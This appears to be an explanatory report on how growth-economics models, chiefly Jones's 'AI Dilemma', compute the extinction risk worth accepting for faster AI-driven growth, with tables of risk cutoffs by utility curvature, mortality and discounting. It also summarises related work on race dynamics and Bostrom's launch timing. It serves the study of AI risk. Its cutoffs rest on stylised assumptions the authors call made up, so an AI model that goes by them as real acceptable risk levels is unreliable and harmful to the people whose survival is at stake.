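# Does the chance that advanced AI ends badly depend on preferences and technology? What economic growth models say

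## What the question means and how the models are built

Growth economics studies why living standards rise, mostly with small mathematical models in which people produce, consume and innovate over time. In recent years several economists have used such models to study two possible effects of advanced artificial intelligence. AI may speed up innovation until incomes grow far faster than the 2 percent a year that the United States has averaged for a century and a half. It may also cause a negative singularity, meaning AI development that ends in human extinction or a comparably complete and permanent loss.

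Whether people's preferences and the limits of technology affect the probability of a negative singularity depends on which probability one means. The models contain three, and preferences can change two of them.

### Three probabilities

An assumed risk is a danger whose level the modeller sets in advance, so it doesn't change with how cautious or greedy the people in the model are. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tries risks of 1 and 2 percent a year and admits that the figures are "completely made up". Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, borrows a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during an AI takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

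A risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a planner would still choose to use AI. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for all of society to maximise its expected welfare. The cutoff measures the planner's willingness to take risks, so one can compute it without knowing how dangerous AI is. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much the planner would pay to avoid the danger.

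The resulting risk is the total probability of catastrophe once everyone in the model has made their choices.

Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carry a one-off 3 percent chance of killing everyone. Let γ be the curvature of preferences, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the numerical values Jones chose, the cutoff, or highest acceptable risk, is 4.9 percent if γ is 2 and 1.9 percent if γ is 3. A planner with γ = 2 therefore goes ahead, and the chance of extinction is 3 percent. A planner with γ = 3 refuses the same AI, and the chance is zero, because Jones's model contains no other way for humanity to end.

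If the 3 were a 1, both planners would go ahead, and if it were a 10, both would refuse. So curvature changes the resulting risk in this example only when the assumed risk lies between the two cutoffs. If competing firms decide instead of a planner, the resulting risk can be well above any cutoff the public would accept.

### What the planner adds up

The planner's objective is discounted expected utility. In continuous time it looks like this:

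W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, from now to infinity

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the wellbeing, or "utility", that a person gets from a year at that level, N is the number of people, S is the probability that humanity still exists at time t, and ρ is the rate at which the planner marks down later utility. The survival term S separates extinction from other disasters. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh explains that a war or a depression lowers c for a while and then c recovers, whereas extinction sets S to zero permanently, so every later year drops out of the sum.

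The discount rate also depends on population growth. If people are born at rate b and die at rate m, the population grows at b − m, and the planner in effect discounts at ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b and m at 1 percent each, for a total of 2 percent. At that rate, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 50 such years today (1 divided by 0.02), compared with 20 at a 5 percent rate. The choice of rate is contentious when lives are at stake. Leigh points out that discounting lives at 5 percent would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people now living.

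A constant risk of extinction acts like a higher discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. The paradox in the title is that a planner who expects the world to end soon anyway has less future to protect.

### Curvature, and why utility can have a ceiling

Nearly everything that these models have to do with preferences sits in one function:

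u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

The logarithm is natural, and ū (read "u-bar") is a constant. An extra dollar adds utility in proportion to c^(−γ). If a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them as before if γ = 1, a quarter as much if γ = 2 and an eighth as much if γ = 3.

When γ is greater than 1, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. The divisor 1 − γ is also negative, so the second term is a negative number that rises towards zero. Utility therefore rises towards ū but never passes it, and economists call such utility bounded.

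When γ = 2, the function reduces to u = ū − 1/c. If we measure consumption so that the average American today has c = 1, Jones's numbers imply ū = 7. A year of life then yields 7 − 1 = 6 units of utility at today's consumption, 6.9 at ten times that, and 7 at infinite consumption, so higher consumption can improve a year of life by at most a sixth. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the possible improvement is about a twelfth. In the logarithmic case (γ = 1), utility has no ceiling, and each tenfold rise in consumption adds another 2.3 units. A planner with γ = 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in exchange for infinite consumption.

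In an ordinary growth model, adding the constant ū to everyone's utility would change no decision. It matters here because the planner compares living with not living. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, an arbitrary choice, so people prefer life only if its utility is positive. With γ above 1 and no ū, utility would be negative at every level of consumption, and everyone would be better off dead. The constant therefore determines how good it is to be alive at all and, when γ exceeds 1, the upper limit on utility.

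Even with this repair, the formula implies that life is worse than death at very low consumption. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or roughly $5,700 a year, and is negative below that. A great many people live on less and presumably consider their lives worth living, so the function is safest as a description of choices in rich countries.

### The value of a year of life

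Nobody can observe ū directly. Economists infer it from the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of current consumption:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

The numerator is the utility of living a year. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, turns it into dollars, and dividing by c turns the dollars into years of consumption.

The evidence for v starts with what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If people will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied "value of a statistical life" is a thousand times that, or $10 million. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That comes to $250,000 per remaining year, and dividing it by consumption of about $40,000 per person gives a v of roughly 6. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), values the whole remaining life at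 once, dividing $10 million by $56,000 of consumption to get about 180 years' worth. Dividing 180 by the same 40 years gives a v of 4.5, which is a quarter lower only because the consumption figure is higher.

One can think of v as an exchange rate between survival and consumption. At v = 6, avoiding a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is worth about 6 percent of that year's consumption. This rate changes as people get richer. For this utility function, v = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, so v rises linearly with consumption when γ = 2 and with the square of consumption when γ = 3. In the logarithmic case, where γ = 1, it rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Greater curvature (a higher γ) therefore reduces the benefit of further growth and increases the value that a richer society places on staying alive.

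### Adding up danger over time

Some models put the whole danger into a single moment, like the one-off 3 percent above. Others spread it out, using a hazard rate: the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Add the hazard up over a stretch of time, call the total H, and the probability of surviving the stretch is

S = e^(−H)

In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it hasn't already happened. The gap between H and the probability widens as H rises, and a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

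Under this formula, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if H stays finite over an unlimited future. This condition is central to *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If the hazard instead starts at 1 percent a year but halves every 50 years, H approaches about 0.72, which leaves humanity a 49 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. In the long run, the starting level matters less than whether the hazard falls towards zero fast enough.

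### Two meanings of "singularity"

In growth theory, a singularity is growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite in finite time. Growiec and Prettner say that output cannot physically do this, though they think growth could approach 20 to 30 percent a year, the rate at which computing power has historically accumulated. Jones uses the infinite case anyway, as the best outcome AI could conceivably produce. This report calls that case an economic singularity to distinguish it from a negative singularity, which is the extreme of failure.

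Definitions of failure also vary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count extinction and any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Growiec and Prettner also count futures in which people survive but remain permanently in a drastically worse condition. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) is a paper about stock prices, largely written by AI agents to a human specification. It uses "negative AI singularity" for a milder outcome, in which a leap in AI productivity displaces the typical investor's labour income and consumption. In its main numerical case, total consumption jumps by 50 percent while the typical household's falls by 25 percent. Chen treats extinction as a separate possibility and assumes both its probability and that of a singularity. Greater curvature in utility (higher γ) makes the loss of a quarter of a household's consumption worse, but death has a utility of zero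 at any γ.

### Three kinds of technological constraint

"What technology can do" also needs to be split into limits on growth and limits on safety, because the two enter the planner's problem at different places.

Limits on growth determine how large the potential gain from AI is. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces this work to a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which AI automates the making of both goods and ideas. The speed of growth then depends on how easily machines can replace people, which tasks remain bottlenecks, and how research turns effort into new ideas. Energy, cooling and the difficulty of shrinking chips further may also slow growth. These limits affect the cutoff, though when γ is above 1, the ceiling on utility already caps the gain. In the example with γ = 2, replacing 10 percent growth with an immediate economic singularity raises the cutoff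 only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

Limits on safety determine how much of the danger anyone can remove, and at what cost. The key quantity is safety productivity, the amount by which a unit of spending or research lowers the hazard rate. In Jones's paper on safety spending the risk of extinction falls as spending x rises, according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending at all, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, α is the effectiveness of spending and N is the number of people who each contribute x. His baseline has δ₀ at 1 percent and φ at one half, so the risk stays above 0.5 percent even if society spends without limit. A planner who cares more about survival will spend more, but no preference can push the risk through that floor. Only refusing the technology could do that, and this particular model takes AI's arrival for granted.

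Finally, danger can be linked to progress in two ways. State risk builds up for each period spent at a given level of technology, as when a deployed AI system has another month in which to go wrong. Transition risk comes from advancing to a new level, for instance by training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. If a laboratory takes 18 months to advance from one level of capability to another, a constant state risk of 1 percent a month gives a 16 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If it takes 36 months to make the same advance and does nothing to improve safety, the chance rises to 30 percent. Transition risk, as Gan defines it, would be the same at either speed because it depends on how far the technology advances.

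Whether stopping is safe depends on this distinction. In Jones's example, the planner who turns AI down faces no further danger. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that a world that already has some risky technology keeps accumulating state risk even if it never invents anything again.

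### Five positions

Economists using these tools have arrived at five views of what governs the risk:

- Curvature decides how much risk is worth taking: in Jones's model a planner with γ near 1 accepts large gambles for the sake of growth, and one with γ of 2 or more accepts only small ones.
- Longer lives can outweigh curvature, also according to Jones, because an AI that lowers ordinary death rates gives people more years, and extra years do not run into the ceiling on utility.
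- Growth makes society safer when preferences are curved enough, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, since richer people give up more consumption for safety and faster progress shortens the time spent in dangerous states.
- The productivity of safety work sets the risk, a view that draws on Gan, for whom a regulator can promise both a cap on danger and a limit on delay only if safety research is productive enough.
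- Developers' incentives set the risk whatever the public prefers: Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that in a large enough market they race towards human-level AI even though reaching it has negative expected value.

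## The view that curvature decides how much risk is worth taking

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, argues for this view in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. He uses two small models to work out how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking in exchange for much faster growth. In one, a planner decides how long to use an AI that adds to the danger every year. In the other, the planner accepts or refuses a single gamble. In both models the planner tolerates far less risk when γ is 2 than when it is 1.

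### Choosing how long to use AI

Suppose consumption per person grows at rate g while people use the AI, and each year of use carries a hazard δ of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption has risen from c₀ to

c = c₀ · e^(gT)

and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The planner chooses only T.

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner picks T, and humanity either dies on the spot or consumes the higher amount forever after. T therefore measures how intensively people use the AI, though it is easiest to think of it in years. Without AI, consumption stays where it is. Expected welfare is

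W = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

where N is the population and ρ is the discount rate.

Now let the planner consider a little more use. An extra year lowers the chance of survival by a fraction δ, which costs δ·u(c) in utility. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c). The planner should continue as long as the gain exceeds the cost:

g · c · u′(c) > δ · u(c)

Dividing both sides by c·u′(c) leaves g on the left. On the right it leaves δ times u(c)/(u′(c)·c), which is v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. So the planner stops when

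v(c) = g/δ

Population and the discount rate cancel out. According to a summary of a lecture Jones gave to Markus' Academy (2023), an online seminar run from Princeton, the planner uses AI until the value of the lives lost at the margin exceeds the gain from growth. A larger population or a more highly valued future would scale up both sides equally. This assumes that everything happens at once, and the discount rate matters again if growth takes time.

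Suppose g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent and v is 6. An extra year of AI then raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner goes ahead. But v rises as people get richer, and when it reaches 10, the expected loss from another year equals the gain.

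How much richer people must be before v reaches 10 depends on γ:

- With log utility (γ = 1), v = 6 + log c, taking today's average American consumption as 1. The logarithm has to rise by 4, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. This takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.
- With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent above today's. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.
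- With γ = 3, v = 6.5c² − 0.5. A 27 percent rise in consumption is enough, it takes 2.4 years, and the chance of extinction is 2 percent.

For comparison, GDP per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

Simple arithmetic shows why the 40-year gamble is worth taking under log utility but not under γ = 2. Under log utility, a year of life yields 6 units of utility today and 10 after consumption rises 55-fold. Multiplying 10 by the 67 percent chance of survival gives 6.7, which is more than 6. Under γ = 2, utility cannot exceed 7, so the same rise in consumption lifts it only from 6 to 6.98. Multiplying 6.98 by 67 percent gives 4.7, so the gamble would reduce expected welfare by more than a fifth.

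The hazard of 1 percent is one of two figures Jones made up. With the other, 2 percent, the planner never uses AI, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3, because the expected loss of life from an extra year of use would be equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain only 10 percent. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

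### What happens at other hazards

Jones's two values of δ are too few to show how curvature and danger interact. The calculations here for other hazards follow easily from the stopping rule and are additions to Jones's own.

The planner starts using AI if g/δ is greater than v today. With 10 percent growth and v = 6, that means any hazard below 1.67 percent a year. Jones chooses the constant ū separately for each γ so that v is always 6 for the average American. As long as γ is at least 1, curvature therefore affects only how long the planner continues using AI, not whether the planner starts.

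The threshold depends on v. If v were 4.5, as the figures in Jones's later paper on safety spending imply, the threshold would be 2.2 percent a year. A planner facing a hazard of 2 percent would then use AI after all, and with log utility would accept a total risk of about 10 percent.

Returning to v = 6, the total probability of extinction that the planner accepts is:

| Hazard per year of use | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
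|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

Making AI safer per year of use makes extinction more likely under log utility. The planner responds to a lower hazard by using AI for so much longer that the total danger goes up. With growth at 10 percent, the formula for the accepted risk is

1 − exp(−(1 − 60δ))

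with δ written as a fraction, so that 1 percent is 0.01. As δ falls towards zero, the accepted risk climbs towards 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent.

With γ = 2, the accepted risk peaks at about 5.4 percent, when the hazard is roughly 0.6 percent a year. Below that hazard, making AI safer also lowers the accepted risk. The planner still uses AI for longer as the hazard falls, but the extra time soon stops being worth the risk, because even a large rise in consumption adds so little utility.

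The high figures for log utility also depend on how much growth the technology can deliver. To reach a total risk of 50 percent, the planner has to run AI for 140 years, which raises consumption to over a million times today's level. The 61 percent in the bottom row requires 940 years of growth at 10 percent. If AI could sustain that rate for only 40 years, a log planner facing a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would accept a total risk of 4 percent, because there would be nothing left to gain by continuing. With γ = 2 and the same hazard, the planner would stop after about 27 years, when consumption had risen 14-fold, so a 40-year limit would make no difference.

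Jones's model also assumes, less visibly, that the economy doesn't grow without AI, so the planner must choose between dangerous growth and none. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, instead lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year whenever AI is off, and lets both growth and danger build up over time. With γ = 1.01, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner then uses AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total risk from 31 percent to 14 percent.

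In the same setup, a planner with γ of 2 or 3 doesn't use AI at all at any discount rate below 7 percent. So Jones finds 4 and 2 percent for these planners because his model gives them no other way to get richer. A planner with nearly logarithmic utility still gambles on AI while the more cautious ones don't use it, so the qualitative result holds and the gap between them, if anything, widens.

### A single gamble

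Jones's second model replaces the made-up yearly hazard with a one-off probability p that everyone dies the moment people adopt AI. If they survive, consumption grows at the faster rate forever. If the planner turns AI down, consumption grows at 2 percent a year with no risk of extinction. The figures here hold death rates constant, but Jones also runs the model with AI that lengthens lives, which raises the cutoffs a great deal.

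Let r be the effective discount rate, which is 2 percent with Jones's values, and again measure consumption so that today's is 1. For γ above 1, total welfare at growth rate g comes to

U(g) = N · [ ū/r − 1/((γ−1) · (r + (γ−1)g)) ]

The first term is what life would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling of utility from now on. The second is the shortfall from that ideal, and faster growth makes it smaller. The planner accepts the gamble if (1 − p)·U with AI is greater than U without it. The risk cutoff is therefore

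p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

With γ = 2, the ceiling on utility is 7, so living at the ceiling forever is worth 7/0.02, or 350 per person. The shortfall from that is 1/0.04, or 25, with ordinary growth and 1/0.12, or 8.3, with 10 percent growth. Welfare is therefore 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. Quintupling the growth rate forever raises welfare by about 5 percent, so the planner will accept at most a 4.9 percent chance of losing everything.

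Jones gives the cutoffs for γ of 1.01, 2 and 3. The row for 1.5 comes from putting that value into his formula:

| γ | 10% growth | Immediate economic singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Most of the fall happens between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5. A planner with γ = 1.5 is much closer to one with γ = 2 than to one with log utility, so small disagreements about curvature matter far more near 1 than between 2 and 3.

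Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Under these cutoffs, if the risk were 5 percent, a planner with γ = 2 would narrowly refuse an AI that brought 10 percent growth but accept one that brought an economic singularity. A planner with γ = 3 would refuse both. At 10 percent, planners with γ of 2 or 3 would refuse both, while one with γ near 1 would still accept either.

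Jones has quoted lower cutoffs when presenting this work. The working paper gives 4.9 percent for γ = 2 and 1.9 percent for γ = 3. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the San Francisco Fed's transcript of a talk he gave there, he puts them at 2 percent and half a percent. His slides from August 2025 give "2% or less" for both. The formula gives similar cutoffs, about 1.8 and 0.5 percent, if the effective discount rate is 0.4 percent instead of 2 percent.

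### Why infinite consumption isn't worth much

With γ = 2, an immediate economic singularity raises welfare to the full 350, compared with 341.7 with 10 percent growth. Jones told SIEPR that 10 percent growth would be just as good as a singularity, since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. This is nearly right when γ is 2 or more but badly wrong near γ = 1, where the singularity raises the cutoff from 35 percent to 93 percent.

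For a singularity, Jones's formula splits neatly into two factors:

p* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)·v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)·g₀/r)

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI.

The first factor is the fraction of the best possible life that people don't yet have. With γ = 2 and v = 6 it is one-seventh, because utility today is 6 out of a possible 7. The second factor is the share of this shortfall that ordinary growth would leave in place, with later years discounted at the planner's rate. With γ = 2, ordinary growth of 2 percent would remove half the shortfall. So the singularity is worth one-seventh times one-half, or 7.1 percent. With γ = 3 the factors are one-thirteenth and one-third, and the cutoff is 2.6 percent.

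Curvature therefore lowers the cutoff in two ways. With higher curvature, people are already closer to the ceiling, and ordinary growth takes them most of the rest of the way. A planner with high γ turns down the singularity partly because waiting for ordinary growth brings nearly the same benefit without the risk.

As γ falls towards 1, both factors approach 1 and the ceiling rises. To keep v at 6 when γ = 1.01, Jones has to set ū at 106, which makes the best conceivable year of life nearly 18 times as good as a year today. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving to enjoy infinite consumption makes expected welfare infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

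When γ is below 1, a planner behaves this way even without a singularity. In the first model with γ = 0.5, utility eventually grows at half the rate of consumption. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, utility eventually rises by 5 percent a year while the chance of being alive falls by 1 percent, so keeping the AI on always improves expected welfare. The planner never turns it off, and extinction becomes virtually certain. The same happens at a 2 percent hazard, which a planner with log utility would refuse from the start.

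Jones calls the result for singularities "unappealing", and notes that economists mostly work with γ above 1 anyway.

### Rich and poor

The value of a year of life rises with consumption whenever γ is at least 1, so people with identical preferences but different incomes should disagree about how much AI risk to accept. Jones argues that the poor have more to gain from extra consumption and would accept larger gambles with their lives than the rich would. According to SIEPR's article, this implies that poorer countries, rather than the United States, may be most willing to tolerate the danger.

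Greater curvature makes the average person more cautious, but it also divides people much more sharply by income. Under the stopping rule, everyone with the same γ would stop using AI at the same level of consumption. With γ = 2, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, that level is about $63,000 a year, 57 percent above the American average of $40,000. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year would want to use AI for 11 years to reach it and would accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. Someone at $40,000 would accept a 4 percent chance, and someone at $80,000 would not want to use AI at all. Under log utility, the same three people would accept chances of 37, 33 and 28 percent.

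Jones adds that very risk-averse people would also be less willing to gamble. This holds for someone at or above average American consumption, but it can reverse for poorer people. If the hazard rises to 3 percent a year, the person on $20,000 refuses the gamble with log utility, accepts a total risk of 6 percent with γ = 2, and accepts 12 percent with γ = 3. Since Jones fits every version of the utility function to the same v at $40,000, greater curvature implies a lower v for anyone below that level. A poor person with high γ values extra consumption enough to accept considerable danger for it.

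His argument seems most natural for the poorest countries, but the formula with γ = 2 doesn't work there because it gives negative utility to anyone so poor. Log utility does give a usable answer at a fiftieth of American consumption, roughly where Jones places the least developed countries. At that level, v is about 2.1, and a person facing a hazard of 2 percent a year would accept a 44 percent chance of extinction, while the average American would refuse to start at that hazard. This result depends on the person expecting to share in the gains, since the model multiplies everyone's consumption by the same factor. A poor person who expected the gains to go elsewhere would have no reason to gamble.

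Individuals can't choose their own level of extinction risk, because whoever turns on the AI chooses for everyone. Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. If so, the people building AI may be taking risks that most of those affected would reject.

### How much the preference for γ above 1 can bear

Jones distrusts log utility partly for a personal reason. In his talk at the San Francisco Fed, he said there was no way he would take the one-in-three gamble, which made him realize that he was "not log utility at all". Many readers will share his reaction, and testing a utility function against a choice one feels sure about is reasonable. But the reaction alone can't show that curvature is the part of the model that needs changing.

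Jones's planner sees no difference between a tenth of the population dying and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, since each individual has the same chance of death either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could lower the cutoffs. Someone might refuse the one-in-three gamble for that reason and still have log utility over consumption. If the planner counts extinction as twice as great a loss as the model does, the cutoff for 10 percent growth under log utility falls from 36 percent to 22 percent, with no change in γ. That is still high, so curvature would still have to explain most of the caution, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart by introspection.

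Growiec and Prettner also choose a γ above 1 for their main results, but they warn that the whole family of utility functions has a limitation. The same parameter determines how prudent the planner is about existential risk, how patient the planner is, and how much the planner minds inequality between generations. Someone could easily be cautious about extinction without caring much that future people will be richer, but these functions can't represent those preferences. Growiec and Prettner add that hardly anyone besides Jones, Trammell and Aschenbrenner has applied these functions to existential risk, and they ask readers to treat their own results with caution.

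The ceiling, ū, may be the weakest part of this view. Jones infers its height from what Americans today will pay to avoid small risks of death, then uses it to value infinite wealth in a world that advanced AI has transformed. Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new medicines, foods and devices may let an infinitely rich person live better now than such a person could have lived a thousand years ago. If so, ū rises as people invent things, and what people pay for safety today can't show how high it will go.

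The highest acceptable risk is very sensitive to the ceiling on utility. Suppose γ is 2 and an economic singularity also doubles the ceiling, from 7 to 14. Welfare with AI is then 700 instead of 350, and the highest acceptable risk rises from 7 percent to 54 percent. γ hasn't changed, so the planner is as averse to risk over today's goods as before.

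## The view that longer lives outweigh the curvature of consumption

The ceiling on utility limits how good a year of life can be, but people can still gain by living longer. Jones argues that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent a year would surely also reduce mortality, perhaps by curing cancer and heart disease. When he adds lower death rates to his model, even planners with a γ of 2 or 3 accept a chance of extinction above one in four.

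### Why extra years escape the ceiling

Jones again uses his single gamble, in which everyone may die the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year regardless of age, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, the death rate halves to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

If the yearly hazard of extinction is δ and the ordinary death rate is m, a person's chance of being alive in T years is

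e^(−(δ + m)T)

Only the sum of extinction risk (δ) and ordinary mortality (m) matters. An AI that raises δ by 0.4 percentage points and lowers m by 0.5 points leaves everyone more likely to be alive next year. Jones describes the two as being "in the same units". The planner has to convert extra consumption into utility before comparing it with death, and extra consumption adds little utility when γ is above 1.

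Fewer deaths also lower the planner's effective discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth 67 years today instead of 50. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, welfare with AI rises from 342 to 458, compared with 325 without AI, and the risk cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Longer lives account for most of the increase in the cutoff, which would still be 26 percent if AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent.

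Jones gives the cutoffs for death rates of 1 and 0.5 percent. The other two rows come from putting different death rates into his formula, with growth at 10 percent throughout:

| Yearly death rate with AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.9% | 40% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.5% | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| 0 | 77% | 53% | 51% |

Cutting deaths by a tenth doubles the cutoff for γ = 2. When deaths halve, the difference between γ = 2 and γ = 3 nearly disappears in relative terms. The cutoff then can't fall below 25 percent, however high γ is, because a planner who places no value on extra consumption still gains a third more discounted life. Adding an immediate economic singularity barely changes the result. With halved mortality, the cutoffs are 30 percent for γ = 2 and 27 percent for γ = 3. So among planners with γ of 2 or more, how much AI improves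 medicine matters far more than the curvature of their preferences.

The argument requires the longer lives to depend on the dangerous AI. Jones assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would halve it anyway, the cutoff for γ = 2 would drop from 29 to about 4 percent. Slow medical progress after AI arrives lowers the cutoff less. If AI halved mortality only after 20 years, the cutoff would still be 23 percent.

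The same offset appears when the planner chooses how long to run the AI. Houlden adds population growth at rate n to that model, so the planner stops when v = g/(δ − n). With 10 percent growth, a 1 percent hazard and γ = 2, an extra half a percentage point of population growth lengthens the use of AI from 4.5 to 11 years and raises the total risk from 4 to 10 percent. If n is at least as large as δ, the planner never has a reason to stop.

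### Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about future generations takes fewer chances with extinction only if AI leaves mortality unchanged.

The table shows the cutoffs for an immediate singularity with γ = 2, where ρ is the planner's time discount rate and b is the birth rate. The first and last rows are Jones's, and the middle row follows from his formula.

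| ρ − b | Mortality stays at 1% | Mortality halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 0 | 4.8% | 52% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |

In the column with unchanged mortality, the cutoff keeps falling towards zero as the effective discount rate does. The benefit of a singularity is finite because ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway, while the future they would be risking keeps growing in value.

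If AI halves mortality, it lowers the effective discount rate and so makes the future worth more. In the last row, the rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so an endless stream of good years is worth 182 years without AI and 2,000 with it. A 9 percent chance of 2,000 years is worth about 180 years, almost as much as 182 years for certain, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 91 percent, even with γ = 3.

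This figure depends heavily on the choice of −0.45 percent. At −0.5 percent, welfare with AI would be infinite and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. The model also holds the birth rate constant, so halving deaths makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, the population is nearly 150 times larger than it would otherwise be.

Jones offers a second example to show that permanent population growth isn't essential. Suppose N people are born every year, each lives for LE years at a constant utility u(c), and the planner doesn't discount the future. Welfare in each year is then

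W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

where δ is now the one-off risk. If 80 million people are born each year and live for 100 years, 8 billion are alive at any time. If they live for 200 years, 16 billion are. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing will accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to move from the first world to the second. Nobody extra is born, but the planner is staking all future births on a coin flip so that whoever is born can live twice as long.

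Population growth accounts for part of the earlier results. If the birth rate is 1 percent a year and the planner counts only people already alive, then with γ = 2 the cutoff falls from 29 to 22 percent for 10 percent growth, and from 91 to 36 percent for a singularity. So the basic case for accepting more risk doesn't depend on valuing additional people, but the most extreme result does.

### Counting only people alive now

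In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this narrower standpoint from the start. He asks what would be best for existing people and leaves aside everyone who might be born later, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and without such technology everyone now living will eventually die too.

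His first model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. This is global life expectancy of about 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

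(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the cutoff would be 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

The 97 percent cutoff depends on valuing a year of life in the 30th century as much as next year. Discounting at 3 percent a year reduces the 40 years to 18, the 1,400 years to 33, and the cutoff to 44 percent. Bostrom then accounts for better lives and diminishing returns to extra years. The cutoffs in the table follow from his formulas and apply when waiting wouldn't make the launch any safer. The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that safety work lowers the danger by 10 percent a year.

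| Version | Cutoff with no safety progress | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, life after launch twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
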